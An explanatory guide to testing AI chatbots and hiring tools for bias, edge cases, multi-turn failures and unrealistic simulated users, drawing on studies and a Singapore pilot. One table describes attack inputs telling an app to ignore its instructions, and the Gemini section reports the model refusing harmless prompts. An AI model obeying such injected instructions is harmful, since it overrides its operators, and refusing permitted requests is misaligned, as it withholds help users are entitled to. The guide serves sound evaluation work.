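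The right tests also depend on where the product will be used. One product in the Singapore pilot was Fourtitude's customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the company was worried about offending Malaysian religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, so the testers wrote hostile prompts for that context. A standard bias benchmark would have been a poor substitute. Google describes BBQ, one of the best known, as covering nine social dimensions relevant to the United States. It also warns that capable models can score close to 99% on such public benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure progress.

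*A Use-Case Specific Dataset for Measuring Dimensions of Responsible Performance* (Sagae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for a single use, in which sellers ask a model to turn a list of product features into a description. The Amazon researchers combined 13 identity groups, including women, Muslims and people with physical disabilities, with product categories and adjectives to make 382 searches of Amazon's shop. The results gave them 7,047 test cases, each with the seller's own description as the verified answer.

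When Llama 3.2 11B wrote the product descriptions, its accuracy barely differed between groups, but an automatic classifier found more sexually explicit language in its descriptions of products for women. The sellers' descriptions, which served as the verified answers, were also more explicit for those products, so a model that matched them closely would reproduce the difference. Experts who check a verified set for factual errors could easily miss this.

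Any list of groups simplifies people's identities. Under US hiring guidelines (EEOC, 2024), employers should keep records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups. In Taiwan, nearly all of an employer's applicants would fall into the same one of those five groups. A team can reduce this problem by letting participants describe themselves in their own words and merging the descriptions into groups only when reporting results.

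### Changing only a name or a stated identity

In one common test design, the tester makes copies of a prompt that differ only in who the person seems to be, for example by changing the name. Because outputs vary by chance, the tester generates several answers to each copy. Graders then compare the answers without knowing which copy produced them. If the answers for one name are systematically worse, the name must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

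Social scientists used names this way long before chatbot testers did. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which researchers sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, got 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal.

Another version states the identity outright. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case appeared 32 times with the same clinical facts, once with no social details and 31 times with the patient assigned to a group, such as Black, homeless or high-income. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often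 as the clinical facts justified.

That last comparison relied on doctors' judgements of what the cases required. Without those judgements, the researchers would have known that the models treated groups differently, but not which treatment was right. A product can also treat every group equally badly, so such tests still need verified answers.

Stating a user's identity in a test prompt is clearer than implying it with a name, but it can make the prompt unnatural, since few people mention their ethnicity when they ask about a payment. Many names suggest a sex, but hardly any suggest a disability.

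### Names in ChatGPT

OpenAI's study applied the name test to real requests. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and when Eloundou and colleagues wrote, it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. They took 1.1 million English prompts from paying users and had a model sort them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They generated new answers under names associated with women or men, and with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. They used only the first message of each conversation because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

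GPT-4o graded the answers on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy and clarity. It found no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

The researchers also looked for harmful stereotypes, which are harder to measure because answers vary anyway. One prompt asked for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time whatever the name, then in a quarter of random pairs a woman will get education and a man engineering. In another quarter, it will be the other way round. The name has no effect, although the first kind of pair looks like a stereotype. The study therefore used a net rate:

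net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

In this example, the net rate is zero. If women got education 60% of the time and men got it 40% of the time, 36% of pairs would fit the stereotype (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% would reverse it (0.4 × 0.4), for a net rate of 20%.

The grader also needed adjustment. When the researchers gave it the group label for each answer, it classified nearly every difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. It performed better when they hid the labels and had it infer which answer a stereotype would assign to which group.

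On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model, but it was higher on some tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. An average over tasks can therefore hide a problem, just as an average over people can.

The result also depended on which product feature supplied the name. Rates were roughly twice as high when ChatGPT got the name from its memory feature as when it got the name from instructions the user had written. A team that tested only one of these features would misjudge the rate for the other.

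The researchers checked the grader by comparing its ratings with those of human raters. For gender, they used 50 pairs of answers to public prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

| Stereotypes about | Correlation with human ratings | Same direction as human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian people | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black people | 0.67 | 74.0% |
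| Hispanic people | 0.34 | 41.8% |

The gender results are therefore much more reliable than those for Hispanic people. The grader's ratings also suggested subtler differences that people might not notice. For example, it rated the language in responses to women's names as simpler in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But its simplicity ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.48, and the researchers treat these findings as a proof of concept.

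This is good evidence that a name alone seldom led the 2024 versions of ChatGPT to give stereotyped answers to English requests. OpenAI tested its own product on private data, so outsiders can't reproduce the exact results, but it published the instructions needed to run similar tests. Even a rate just under one in a thousand could affect many people, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

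### What a change of name leaves out

People in different groups also ask about different things and write in different ways. A name test deliberately holds both constant, so it can't show whether the product handles those differences well. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they tested only English, two genders and four racial groups. They cite earlier research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers when a profile described the user as having limited English or less education.

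Writing style alone can affect the advice people get. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) tested models on patients' messages altered to include typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic language, with the clinical facts unchanged. The models became more likely to tell patients to manage their condition at home. People who are anxious or struggle with written English are more likely to write such messages, so this fault could harm them even if the product has no information about who they are.

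### Gathering questions from members of each group

To find problems like these, a team needs questions from the people affected. The department might recruit Welsh speakers, carers and disabled claimants through advice centres and pay them. Each participant would describe a real situation and ask the chatbot about it as they normally would, using their own phone, screen reader or voice input. A benefits adviser would then write the verified answer, and a grader would mark the chatbot's reply without knowing the participant's group.

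The results are more realistic than those of a name test but harder to interpret, because the groups may ask about different things. If the chatbot is right on 96% of simple questions and 80% of complicated ones, whoever asks, it will be less accurate overall for a group that asks a larger share of complicated questions.

| Group | Simple questions | Complicated questions | Overall share right |
|---|---|---|---|
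| Claimants without a disability | 75% | 25% | 92% |
| Disabled claimants | 25% | 75% | 84% |

If the team compared questions of similar difficulty, it would find no difference between the groups, but disabled claimants would still get twice as many wrong answers overall. The department should report both results, because the overall gap shows who is worse off and the comparison by difficulty shows that the department needs to improve answers to complicated questions.

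To check whether errors come from a question's wording or its subject matter, an adviser can rewrite each question in standard English while keeping all the facts. If the chatbot answers the rewritten version correctly but the original wrongly, the original wording is a likely cause. Asking both versions several times helps rule out chance.

These tests raise a privacy problem because the team must know who belongs to each group to compare them. Guessing ethnicity or disability from ordinary users' names and messages would be intrusive and often wrong. Volunteers can decide what to disclose, and the team can store those details separately from the volunteers' questions. The team should also avoid publishing unusual cases from small groups, because a disabled Welsh speaker with a rare household arrangement may be easy to identify even without a name.

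To protect the privacy of OpenAI's users, Eloundou and colleagues removed personal details from the private prompts, had a model analyse them so that fewer people would read them, and showed human raters only chats from public collections. As a result, the human check on the grader used different chats from the main study.

### Testing in several languages and dialects

Translating a verified set is a quick way to start testing another language. The team can compare results directly because every question has a counterpart in the original. A fluent subject expert should check the answers as well as the translations, because some facts vary by country. For example, one rubric translated into Japanese still contained Brazilian emergency numbers.

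Translated questions tend to be tidier than what people write. Welsh speakers may mix in English terms for benefits, use regional words or leave out accents, so the team also needs questions that people originally wrote in Welsh. For dialects, speakers can reword existing questions as they would ask them. This is safer than having a model imitate the dialect, which may produce a caricature.

When a product scores worse in one language, testing its parts separately helps the team find the cause. The search step may fail to match a Welsh question with an English page, the filter may block a harmless word it doesn't recognise, or the model may find the right rule and explain it badly. The grader may also be at fault, as in the earlier Welsh example. If the search step finds the right page only after someone translates the question into English, the team can start by checking how that step handles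 Welsh.

### The impact ratio and the MIND Interview test

Once a team has a result for each group, it has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Hiring has a long-established measure for this:

impact ratio = success rate of a group ÷ success rate of the most successful group

If a tool approves 45% of women and 60% of men, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the EEOC's guidelines, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

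The rule's legal status in the US may change. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review. The National Law Review says that the EEOC planned to finalize the withdrawal in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and that this would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

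Testers used this ratio for one product in the Singapore pilot. MIND Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells a tool that scores candidates' answers to an employer's top three interview questions, for hiring managers to use in early screening. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI tested the tool for bias. The firm created artificial candidates who differed in sex, race or both, gave them identical answers, and compared their scores. It calculated impact ratios for each sex, each race and each combination of the two, with 0.80 as the minimum. The test followed New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

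The testers found it hard to create realistic profiles without changing something else that might affect the score. Scores also varied between runs, so the testers repeated the test and used statistics to calculate the minimum number of runs.

A tool that gave every candidate the same score would have a perfect impact ratio but be useless, so Fairly AI also wrote good and bad answers to each question and checked that the good ones scored above the mean and the bad ones below it. For age, it instead reviewed the interview questions and scanned the tool's summaries and reasoning for information about candidates' ages, which employment laws in several countries restrict.

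Testing identical answers with different candidate profiles shows whether the profile affects the score, but real candidates also differ in how they write and speak. The tool might give lower scores to good answers in non-native English. It can also transcribe video or audio, which the pilot did not test. If it makes more transcription errors for some accents, those candidates could get lower scores.

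Interview tools usually give scores instead of passing or failing people, so the tester needs to define success. Eightfold's *Responsible AI*, a page from another hiring-software company, counts candidates as successful if they score at or above the median for all candidates. That is reasonable for a varied group of applicants but can mislead when the answers are identical. Suppose a tool gives every man 71 and every woman 70 for the same answer. With equal numbers of men and women, the median is 70.5, so all the men succeed, none of the women do, and the impact ratio is zero. The tester should also report the one-point difference in scores.

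BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), an audit of Eightfold's AI interviewer, shows that data on race are still hard to get. Because historical data were limited, the analysis by race relied on interviews in which language models played the candidates, and only the candidates' names indicated their race. BABL AI highlighted this and warned that real interviews might differ. The OECD similarly warns that the artificial data in another company's audits may lack the nuance of real applications and fail to keep up with changes in who applies.

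### When a high ratio hides a large gap

The impact ratio is less useful when nearly every case should succeed, as with a chatbot's answers. If the chatbot is right 96% of the time for one group and 99% for another, the ratio is 0.97, far above 0.80. But the first group gets wrong answers four times as often, 4% of the time compared with 1%.

| Success rates | Impact ratio | Gap | Ratio of failure rates |
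|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 60% | 0.75 | 15 points | 1.4 |
| 96% and 99% | 0.97 | 3 points | 4 |
| 99.6% and 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.3 points | 4 |

The ratio of failure rates can in turn exaggerate a difference. In the last row it is still 4, although the gap is only three answers in a thousand. Sagae and colleagues found something similar when they compared product categories. A classifier gave descriptions of sexual wellness products toxicity scores more than 20 times as high as those for appliances, but the average score across all descriptions was only 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier was also reacting to words that are necessary to describe those products accurately.

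A team can avoid both problems by reporting each group's success rate, the gap in percentage points and the number of extra failures. For every 10,000 questions from each group, the 96% group receives 400 wrong answers and the 99% group receives 100. The department can then ask how the extra 300 wrong answers would harm people.

Equal results are not always best. A chatbot that is right 93% of the time for one group and 98% for another serves both better than one that is right 90% of the time for each. A sensible standard would set a minimum success rate for every group as well as a limit on the gap between them. If it only limited the gap, a team could meet it by making the product worse for the group it serves best.

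### Gemini's images

All these measures assume that the groups should get similar results. But the correct answer sometimes depends on the group, and a product that ignores the difference makes a mistake.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app began to generate images of people. Google paused the feature about three weeks later, after users complained of inaccurate and offensive pictures, including racially diverse Nazis. Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, but it had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

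Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, also said that users who ask for images of football players or a person walking a dog may want to see people of different ethnicities. He added that those who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

A test that measured only the diversity of the images would have rewarded this fault. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised better launch processes and evaluations.

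### Should a product ignore group membership?

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness tests have the same flaw as Gemini. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. A model could get a perfect score on those 32 by ignoring group membership.

There are good reasons to test whether a product treats groups equally. Equal treatment protects people from arbitrary discrimination, and a product can't reliably tell who someone is from a name. Equal treatment is also easy to measure, because a tester only has to change the group and see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues accept that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair, but they object that the tests leave out situations where the difference matters. For example, US law has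 required men but not women to register for a military draft, and an employer may have to make an exception to a ban on headwear for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. They use two metrics:

difference awareness = correct answers to "different" questions ÷ all "different" questions

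contextual awareness = correct answers to "different" questions ÷ (those correct answers + "same" questions on which the model wrongly chose a group)

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 "different" questions correctly and wrongly picks a group on 200 of 1,000 "same" questions. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 75%. A model that always answers "treat them the same" scores zero on difference awareness. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one on every "different" question, scores 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness.

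GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored between 95% and 100% on two established fairness benchmarks, but seldom scored above 75% on the new metrics. Among the ten models tested in late 2024, more capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

When the researchers added fairness instructions, such as a request for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now said that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to treat groups differently when they shouldn't. A product team that adds a line about fairness to its instructions should therefore rerun its factual questions about groups.

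Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer another explanation for the low scores, suggesting that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. To test this, they had models first decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment, then answer the question. Across ten models and four of the sets, this two-step prompt gave the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set.

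The improvement suggests that some of the earlier failures came from how researchers asked the questions. It does not show that the models can reliably identify when to apply a difference. In some cases, giving a model the correct result of the first step did not improve its final answer or made it worse. The 28 wins are also only in difference awareness, a score that a model can raise by choosing a group too often, so a team that tries the two-step prompt should check both metrics.

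### Paired tests for a product

The two views conflict less in practice when a team separates what a product infers about someone from the relevant facts it was given. For example, the SNAP asset limit it states should be higher if someone in the household has a disability, but should not change with the claimant's name. A test set can include both kinds of change.

| Product | Change that should make no difference | Change that should make a difference |
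|---|---|---|
| SNAP assistant, in a state that applies the limit | The claimant is called Lakisha instead of Emily | The claimant mentions a disabled person in the household |
| Legal assistant, on a shop's ban on headwear | An applicant wears a Jewish skullcap instead of a hijab | An applicant wears a baseball cap instead of a hijab |
| Image generator | The user asks for a dog walker in a park instead of on a street, and should still get a range of people | The user asks for a white veterinarian instead of any veterinarian |

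The team should report the two columns separately. If it averages them, a product that ignores every difference can still score 50%, and improvements in one column can hide new faults in the other.

Pairs based on law or official rules have answers that an expert can verify. Other answers depend on values, as with Wang and colleagues' questions about who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party, or whether there should be greater efforts to recruit Black Americans into an occupation. The researchers expect some users to disagree with the values behind such questions, and advise choosing the sets that suit the task instead of averaging scores across all eight. They note that half the sets are specific to the United States and that the rest probably reflect Western values.

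If a product has to deal with such topics, the people responsible for it should consult members of the groups concerned before deciding how it should respond. The test set can then record the expected answer as the organisation's policy, along with the reasons, so that nobody later mistakes it for a verified fact.

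## How do teams choose usage scenarios and find edge cases?

The benefits chatbot's users also differ in how they use it. One types a short question about payment dates, another uses a phone to dictate a long account of a missed payment, and someone else pastes in a hostile message to see what happens. The team has to decide which situations to test and how to find unusual ones its staff wouldn't think of.

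### Common use, edge cases and attacks

Ordinary questions, edge cases and deliberate attacks need separate test cases because they call for different responses. The Cabinet Office's *Explore the chat*, a demonstration of a chatbot for a local council, illustrates this with a bank of questions. The chatbot should answer a question about bin collections and link to its source. If someone asks about train times, it should say that it doesn't have the information. It should refer a person who wants to register a death to a council officer, and politely refuse a hostile request.

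Google's Chrome for Developers site gives a sample test set for ThemeBuilder, an app that writes a motto and picks colours for a company's website.

| Kind of input | Cases | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | A clear description of a company | A suitable theme |
| Edge case | 16 | A company called "Gym", described only as "Gym." | An error for too little information |
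| Attack | 6 | A description that tells the app to ignore its instructions | A safety block |

Suppose one version of the app fails only six of the edge cases, and another fails only the tests for all six attacks. Both score 24 out of 30, or 80%, although the second stops none of the attacks. The combined score also poorly reflects ordinary use, because edge cases make up more than half the set. If 5% of real inputs resembled the edge cases and the rest were ordinary, the first version would succeed about 98% of the time.

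A team has to decide how it wants the app to behave before it writes an edge case, as the "Gym" example shows. In another version of that example in Chrome's guidance, the app passes if it writes a generic fitness motto and fails if it invents a speciality such as yoga. The policies in the two versions are both reasonable, but the app can't satisfy both.

Different kinds of input may also need different metrics. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so the share of attacks that fail doesn't fully describe the risk. In the AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI suggests measuring fixed test sets by pass rate, simulated edge cases by critical failures per few thousand runs, and attacks by how long they take to get past the safeguards.

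### Drawing up a grid of scenarios

A grid helps a team notice situations it has forgotten. The team lists the ways uses of the product can differ, then the main values each can take.

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Task (8) | Check eligibility, estimate a payment, start a claim, report a change, chase a missed payment, send evidence, challenge a decision, repay an overpayment |
| Language (6) | English, Welsh, Polish, Urdu, Punjabi, Arabic |
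| User (5) | Claimant, carer, parent, pensioner, adviser acting for someone else |
| Input form (4) | Short typed question, long pasted letter, speech, photograph |

This grid has 8 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 960 combinations. Pairwise coverage needs fewer cases. It requires each value to appear at least once with every value of every other dimension. For example, at least one case must combine Welsh with speech, and at least one must combine a carer with a photograph. The set needs at least 48 cases, because there are 8 × 6 pairs of task and language and each case can contain only one of them.

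For this grid, 48 cases are also enough. The team numbers the values in each row from 0, writes one case for every task in every language, and chooses the other two values from remainders:

user = remainder of (task + language) ÷ 5

input form = remainder of (task + 3 × language) ÷ 4

Chasing a missed payment is task 4 and Welsh is language 1, which gives user 0 and input form 3. In this case, a claimant asks in Welsh about a missed payment and sends a photograph. Software can produce similar lists for other grids and leave out impossible combinations.

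Pairwise coverage can miss faults that appear only when three conditions occur together. For example, a chatbot might fail only when a carer speaks to it in Welsh. The grid has 120 combinations of language, user and input form, and 48 cases can include at most 40% of them. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 240 cases. Even when a case includes the faulty combination, the chatbot may pass by luck.

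The grid also gives rare and common combinations the same weight, so the department shouldn't treat the average score on a pairwise set as an estimate of how often users will get a right answer. It should also add cases for the most frequent tasks and for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Where edge cases come from

A grid contains only the dimensions its designers thought of. Complaints, appeals and telephone records can reveal others, even before the product has any users of its own. If a product's output goes through a member of staff, the AI Verify Foundation suggests looking at cases where that person ignores or overrules it.

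Experts remember difficult cases better when asked a specific question. A benefits adviser may struggle to list "edge cases" but can probably describe the last claim that took all afternoon, or the rule that new colleagues most often get wrong. Chrome for Developers also recommends adding inputs on which experts disagree and types of user missing from the set. Most of ThemeBuilder's examples were technology start-ups and trendy coffee shops, so the guidance suggests adding insurance agencies and mechanics.

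Teams can then use each difficult case as a pattern for others. A model can write variations on it, or a program can systematically alter ordinary inputs.

### Altered data in an anti-money-laundering assistant

In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Resaro tested FinMate partly with such alterations, known as perturbations. FinMate is an assistant made by Tookitaki, which sells software that helps financial institutions investigate possible money laundering. The assistant summarises alerts about suspicious activity and answers investigators' questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) lists the cases Resaro used.

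| Part of the test | Cases |
|---|---|
| Summaries in English, spread across alerts with up to two people, three or four, and five or more | 200 |
| Summaries in Mandarin | 100 |
| Summaries based on altered data | 100 |
| Questions to the chatbot, including attempts at misuse | 300 |

The foundation's main report describes the altered items as 100 ordinary queries that Resaro changed, while the case study counts them as inputs for summaries. Resaro made four kinds of change:

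| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing values | Fill an empty field with nonsense |
| Typing and format errors | Misspell a customer's name or write a date in the wrong format |
| Numeric and logical errors | Give a customer a negative age, or make two related fields disagree |
| Wrong categories | Put a customer in a category that doesn't exist |

Changes like these are easy to automate, but the right response to them is less obvious. If a record gives a customer's age as −34, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful to the record, and a grader that only compares the two will pass it, but an investigator would want a warning. One lesson from the test was that FinMate's instructions should specify how to deal with anomalies. For every kind of change, the team has to decide whether the output should stay the same, change or point out a problem. Filling an empty field with nonsense also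 doesn't test the simpler case, where the field stays empty.

It helps to run the original and altered versions as pairs. If FinMate handled 92 of 100 original records correctly and 85 of the altered ones, the seven-point drop could be the net result of ten new failures and three new successes. Comparing the two versions of each record would show which changes caused them.

Resaro tested misuse separately. Its staff wrote requests that broke anti-money-laundering policies, generated random variations, and checked whether FinMate refused. The two companies spent about 150 hours on the whole exercise. Resaro had no real client data and found it hard to invent data that was realistic and varied enough to include edge cases.

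### Tests that need no verified answer

A tester can sometimes predict how two outputs should relate without knowing the correct output for either input. For example, a chatbot should give the same advice if a question contains a typing error that doesn't change its meaning. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing.

CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh published in 2020, applied the idea to language software. It uses a grid that pairs abilities, such as handling negation, with types of test. Some tests are simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline, and checks that the program's rating of the tweet's mood stays the same. A directional test checks that a change doesn't move the rating the wrong way. Adding an insult to the tweet, for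 example, shouldn't make the rating more positive. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

The same kinds of test work for the benefits chatbot:

| Change to the question | Expected relation between the answers |
|---|---|
| Add two typing errors | The advice stays the same |
| Put the facts in a different order | The advice stays the same |
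| Raise the household's earnings and nothing else | The estimated payment doesn't rise |
| Say that a partner has moved out instead of in | The advice changes |

The paired tests for names and disabilities in the previous section also use this method. A team can run thousands of questions this way without labelling the correct answers, but a chatbot that is consistently wrong can still pass.

A grader also has to decide whether two free-text answers agree. The AI Verify Foundation reports that testers of Standard Chartered's email tool produced several drafts from the same inputs and compared the drafts' embeddings using cosine similarity. Such scores can miss a single wrong figure, so a stricter consistency test would extract the important facts from each draft and compare those.

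### What changes in a longer conversation

Most verified test sets consist of single, complete questions, but people often explain what they need bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how this affects models by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one request, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the user asks how long he will take to have 60. A simulated user might mention the melting last. Until then, the answer appears to be three hours, but it is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

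In more than 200,000 simulated conversations covering 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when the user gave the complete request at once to 65% when the user revealed it gradually. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it. Their best results fell only slightly, but results varied much more from one run to the next.

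Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also had simulated users correct earlier details and switch from one task to a related one. Each kind of change happened twice in a conversation, and the last message always led back to a problem with a known answer. GPT 5.5 got these shares right:

| Conversation | Maths problems | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| One complete request | 99.0% | 80.0% |
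| User reveals details gradually | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| User corrects details | 97.0% | 77.0% |
| User switches task | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Corrections and switches | 84.5% | 68.0% |
| All three kinds of change | 80.5% | 71.0% |

On the maths problems, the full combination was harder than corrections and switches alone, which is the kind of effect that pairwise coverage can miss. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the four-point difference is eight problems out of 200, the last conversation also contains two more changes, and the database results showed the opposite. The evidence that switching tasks lowers scores is much clearer. Restating everything the user currently wanted at each turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries with task switches from 65% to 75%.

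Products that search documents have the added difficulty of deciding what to search for after each message. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, turned 750 questions into conversations and ran 1.5 million simulations with ten models and several search methods. Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points. These figures may understate the problem, because the researchers scored each conversation by its best answer, and a user might have acted on an earlier, worse one.

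Handa and Azad also put all the pieces of a question into one message as a list, which is a useful control for a product team. If the chatbot fails on the list, the rewording probably caused the failure. If it answers correctly from the list but fails when the same facts arrive one at a time, the problem is how it manages the conversation.

Conversation length alone seems to be a small problem for strong models. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how personal assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 kept 94.0% of its initially correct answers deep into a long exchange, while openly available models lost far more. This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because using an old fact is a different task from revising an answer.

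In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute models' poorer performance in multi-turn conversation to a communication breakdown between user and model rather than a lack of ability. They added a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, which significantly reduced the performance loss. A product team could build such a component without changing the model, which is a good reason to test the whole product in multi-turn conversation.

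Multi-turn tests should also recheck behaviour that was correct in earlier turns. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote programs while a user added requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. Testing only the newest requirement would have missed these losses.

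Real conversations show a similar decline. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses patients' actual sequences of questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 two questions later. The cause is less clear here, because follow-up questions may be harder.

### Simulated travellers at Changi Airport

Teams often test conversations in bulk by having a model play the user, as in the refusal test of Changi Airport's AskMax. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Guardrails AI drew up types of traveller with the airport's business staff, then produced the conversations by combining people's ideas with automatic generation.

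Besides the classifier for refusals, the firm used two graders. One split AskMax's replies into individual claims and checked them against the airport's documents, and the other screened for toxic language. Matching the graders' decisions to the criteria agreed with the airport took three or four rounds of adjustment. The testers also changed their priorities partway through when they saw problems recurring.

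Basing the conversations on the airport's documents suited the test for needless refusals, because AskMax should have been able to answer questions drawn from them. It was less suited to finding questions that travellers ask but the documents don't cover. The AI Verify Foundation's case study describes generating the conversations first and then replaying them against a copy of AskMax. If the travellers' messages were fixed beforehand, the simulated travellers couldn't object when AskMax misunderstood them.

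### Do synthetic cases widen coverage?

Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) claims that its synthetic cases provide coverage beyond "what any manual test set can achieve". Joe Chiu, a vice president at Changi Airport Group, partly supports this claim, saying that the simulation helped identify cases the airport had overlooked or tested too little. But Guardrails AI sells the simulation software, and neither company has published a comparison with a manually written test set.

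Generating more conversations doesn't necessarily add more kinds of user. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation, while simulators that relied on written instructions averaged 309 to 2,102. Most of these simulators also made fewer language errors than real users, disclosed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more often.

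The instructions for generating test cases can make this worse. Resaro asked for typos and ambiguous situations in its questions for FinMate, but also told the model that "every query must be clear, specific, and unambiguous". A model that followed that instruction would leave out much of what makes real questions difficult.

Testing with clear, cooperative users can inflate a product's score. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and the same customer-service agent then served 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators, most of which gave higher success rates than people did. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's,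 and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The simulators also tended to supply all the details at once.

A team can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used shopping tasks from the same benchmark and found that the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. With US participants, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation. Some of the second gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers picked the tasks by their results in only five simulated runs, and an agent that fails a task five times may well succeed on the sixth. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than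 for speakers of Standard American English.

### Making simulated users more realistic

The best evidence for simulation comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations between people and AI assistants on maths tutoring or document writing. It gave each simulator a detailed profile of a real user, including their knowledge, message length and feedback style. With these profiles, the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

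This is compatible with the inflated scores because the correlation Dou and colleagues used measures whether two sets of ratings rank the assistants similarly. A simulator that added ten points to every assistant's score would not change the ranking. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot but too lenient to show whether either one meets a release threshold. The profiles also came from people's past conversations, which a team with a new product may not have.

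Other methods include starting with a real user's first message and training a model on human conversations, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, UserLM, a model trained to write like a chatbot user, came closest to real behaviour overall, but on the customer-service tasks it sometimes introduced itself as the agent instead of the customer. Instructing a simulator to be more realistic doesn't reliably work either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about human customers, some habits became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

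Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set that covers each domain and includes easy and hard tasks. If the two methods rank the versions differently, the team shouldn't rely on the ranking from the simulators.
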